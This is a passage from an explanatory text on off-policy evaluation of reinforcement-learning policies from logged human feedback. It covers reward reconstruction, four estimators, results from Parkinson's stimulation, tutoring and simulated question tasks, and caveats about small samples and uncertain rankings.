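If the main road deserves the same reward in both deliveries, hitting a kerb hard must be worth six points less than hitting it gently, even though nobody rated the kerbs themselves. The side street must be worth the same as the main road. If the robot had hit kerbs hard only on side streets, the ratings could not show whether customers disliked the hard kerb hits or the side streets. Live feedback has the same weakness when two actions always occur together.

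Summing the rewards also assumes that a person judges each event separately, which isn't true of someone who forgives one jolt but not two. The network can learn some of this pattern if its summary of the situation records the first jolt, because it can then score the second one differently.

*HOPE* describes a simpler version of the idea. The method also fits step rewards that add up to the final outcome, then identifies moments when the choice of action matters a great deal and replaces the reward at each one with the average from similar moments in similar people's records.

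### Patients, students and a simulator

Gao, Gao and colleagues tested their method on four people with Parkinson's disease who have electrodes implanted in the brain. A policy adjusts the strength of the electrical stimulation every two seconds, in sessions of at least 300 steps. Its automatic reward penalises battery use and a brain signal linked to symptoms. The human score comes at the end of a session. Half is the patient's satisfaction from 1 to 10, a quarter is how fast they can open and close a hand, and a quarter is how much they shake.

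For each patient, the researchers estimated the human scores of six new policies from sessions recorded under other policies, then compared the estimates with results from more than 100 minutes of clinical testing per policy. The automatic reward predicted the human score poorly. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they put the policies in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite, was −0.2, −0.6, 0.09 and 0.09 for the four patients.

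The second test used records of 1,288 students on a university statistics course. At each of 12 problems, a tutoring program let the student work alone, gave hints or showed the solution. The human score was the improvement between an exam before and an exam after, which is an outcome rather than an opinion. The researchers used four years of records to predict how four policies would do in the fifth year. In the third test, which involved no people, language models asked questions to identify a picture, and a program scored how much they had found out.

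Each test used four estimators. Importance weighting applied the weights step by step. The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a prediction of future reward to reduce the variance the weights cause. DICE estimates how much more often each pair of situation and action would occur under the new policy than it does in the records, which avoids multiplying weights over many steps. Fitted Q-evaluation uses no weights and learns from the records what each action is worth if the new policy acts from then on. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true scores, first with the whole rating placed on the last step and then with reconstructed step rewards. The figures for patients are averages over the four estimators.

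| Estimator | Patients | Students | Simulated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.64 |
| Doubly robust | 0.56 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.53 | 0.08 → 0.59 |
| DICE | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.53 | −0.13 → 0.06 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.12 → 0.55 |

Reconstruction improved the ranking of policies in every comparison and usually reduced the error in their estimated values. With importance weighting, the average error fell from 0.66 to 0.29 for the patients and from 0.77 to 0.57 for the students. In the simulation it rose from 0.40 to 0.56, so a change that improves the ranking can still make the value estimates less accurate.

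The earlier calculation suggests that importance weighting should have been unusable over 300 steps. It may have worked because clinicians confined every policy to a narrow range of stimulation strengths, which kept the old and new policies' choices similar.

Like GUIDE's 5,000 episodes, these results rest on fewer observations than they seem to. The error margins that Gao, Gao and colleagues report come from repeating the computation with three random seeds, so they measure variation between runs of the algorithm, not between patients. The study had only four patients. Importance weighting reduced the error for all four, but for one only from 0.44 to 0.43.

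The true rankings are also uncertain. For one patient, five of the six policies had human scores within about 4 percent of each other, while the sixth scored less than half as much. The sixth is easy to tell from the rest, but the order of the other five could easily change if the clinicians repeated the tests. Close results were likely because clinicians had screened out risky policies beforehand.

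In the tutoring test, a rank correlation of 0.8 across four policies means that one neighbouring pair was swapped. A random ordering would do at least that well one time in six. The true scores came from 140 students, about 35 per policy.

The tutoring results are discouraging for an evaluator who must choose which policy to deploy. With importance weighting and reconstructed rewards, the policy with the highest estimate achieved on average 41 percent less improvement than the best policy. When the estimator placed the whole rating on the last step, the shortfall was 36 percent. Reconstructing the rewards gave a better ranking but not a better choice, because the estimator still ranked the wrong policy first.

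Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues note in *HOPE* that, in earlier work, some tutoring policies chosen using an older estimate, expected cumulative reward, did no better with real students than random policies. They recommend adding significance tests to the usual error measures, so that readers can see whether a difference between policies could be due to chance.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) studies more generally when existing feedback can replace new feedback. It proposes estimators that first fit a model of how people respond and estimators that don't, and tests both kinds on synthetic and real data. The model-based estimators can use every record, but any errors in the model carry over to their estimates.

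Before relying on any of these estimators for the delivery robot, the company can check it against its own trial. The company uses the records of the copies that learned without feedback to estimate how the trained copies would do, then compares the estimates with what the judges and customers said about the trained copies. If the estimator would have picked a poor copy in this check, the company should not use it to choose the next version. An estimator that passes has been tested on only one pair of policies, so a very different new robot would need its own trial.
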